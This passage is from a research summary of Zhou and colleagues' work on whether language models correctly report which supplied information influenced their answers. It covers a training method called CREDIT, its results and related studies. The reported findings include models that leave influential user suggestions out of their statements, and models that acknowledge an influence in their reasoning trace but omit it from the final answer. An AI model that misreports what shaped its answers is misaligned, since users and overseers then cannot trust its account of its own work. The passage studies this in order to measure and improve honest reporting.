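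Zhou and colleagues score the statements by balanced accuracy, which averages how often the model names influential information and how often it leaves out non-influential information. A model that always names the suggestion, never names it, or guesses at random scores 0.50.

Eleven leading models from several developers scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them named only 1 to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini named 71%, but it also named 65% of non-influential suggestions, so it scored only 0.53. GPT-5.5 named 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of non-influential ones, and scored 0.66.

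### Training models to report dependence

Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models to make better statements, with a method they call CREDIT. Each model answers questions that come with a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, the output of a tool or another AI's answer. The removal test labels each case, so no person has to, and a program rewrites the final statement to match. The model then trains on its own reasoning and answer with the corrected statement attached.

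Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86 after training. Before training, it omitted every influential suggestion. Afterwards it omitted 14% of them and wrongly named 14% of the non-influential ones. But naming the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scored 0.76 to 0.89 without any training. This rule works because these models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them, and a suggestion always counts as non-influential when the answer differs from it.

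The fairer test therefore uses the answers that agree with the suggestion, on which the rule can only score 0.50. The table gives balanced accuracy for three of the models before and after training.

| Model | All answers | Answers that agreed with the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49, 0.86 | 0.49, 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.68, 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60, 0.87 | 0.64, 0.74 |

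The models did learn to distinguish dependence from agreement, though less well than the overall scores suggest.

Simpler methods did not achieve this with Qwen3-8B. Telling the model to name information only if its answer would change without that information gave a score of 0.51. Training with the statements shuffled among the examples gave 0.50, so the gain did not come from learning the format. Training the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning instead gave 0.74 for the acknowledgments in the trace but 0.50 for the final statements. A model can thus mention an influence in the trace and leave it out of the answer the user reads.

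CREDIT had a similar problem in the other direction. The models often drafted a statement in their reasoning before writing the final one. Training improved the final statements, but they contradicted the draft in 26% of responses that contained a draft, up from 2% before training.

The skill carried over to some new kinds of information. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.51 to 0.75 on answers hidden in a question's metadata and from 0.68 to 0.79 on suggestions from a user who claimed expertise, but these gains shrank when the wording changed. It barely improved on notes in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), going from 0.62 to 0.63. Training only on user suggestions made the model worse at reporting reliance on tools, from 0.72 to 0.53, because it learned to name either the user's suggestion or nothing.

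When the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, the score for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.64 to 0.75. But when the answer depended on another AI's answer, the two trained Qwen3 models named that source in only 8 to 9% of cases.

A model could learn to give better reports without observing its own computation, by recognising questions it would probably get wrong without help and saying the suggestion influenced its answers to those. Zhou and colleagues therefore claim accurate self-attribution, not introspection. They found that their trained models did better than a baseline that asked the untrained model whether it knew the answer, so a model's stated knowledge does not explain the whole result.

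### From supplied information to reasoning steps

CREDIT tests a model's reports about information in the prompt and does not examine which steps of the trace the answer depended on. A brief literature search found no study that asks a model to name the steps that supported its answer and then removes those steps to check the reply.

In the closest result, from Du and colleagues, one of the four judges was Qwen3-1.7B, which had also written the traces, so in effect it rated the importance of its own steps. It did worse than the best judge, which fell far short of the noise ceiling. But Qwen3-1.7B was given the finished response as ordinary text, and the experiment was not designed to test whether a model can judge its own steps better than an outside judge can. Nikankin and colleagues tested a ranking of steps by removing the steps, but the ranking came from an outside judge.

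CREDIT's removal test could be adapted to steps, but the researchers would have to decide what counts as removal. In the invented 66666 trace, deletion points to step 5, from which the model can copy the answer, while resampling points to step 3, which makes the correction likely. A model that named step 3 would be right only by the resampling test. Researchers asking a model to name a step would therefore have to specify the comparison, for instance by asking which step, if replaced with something else, would most reduce the chance of reaching the same answer.
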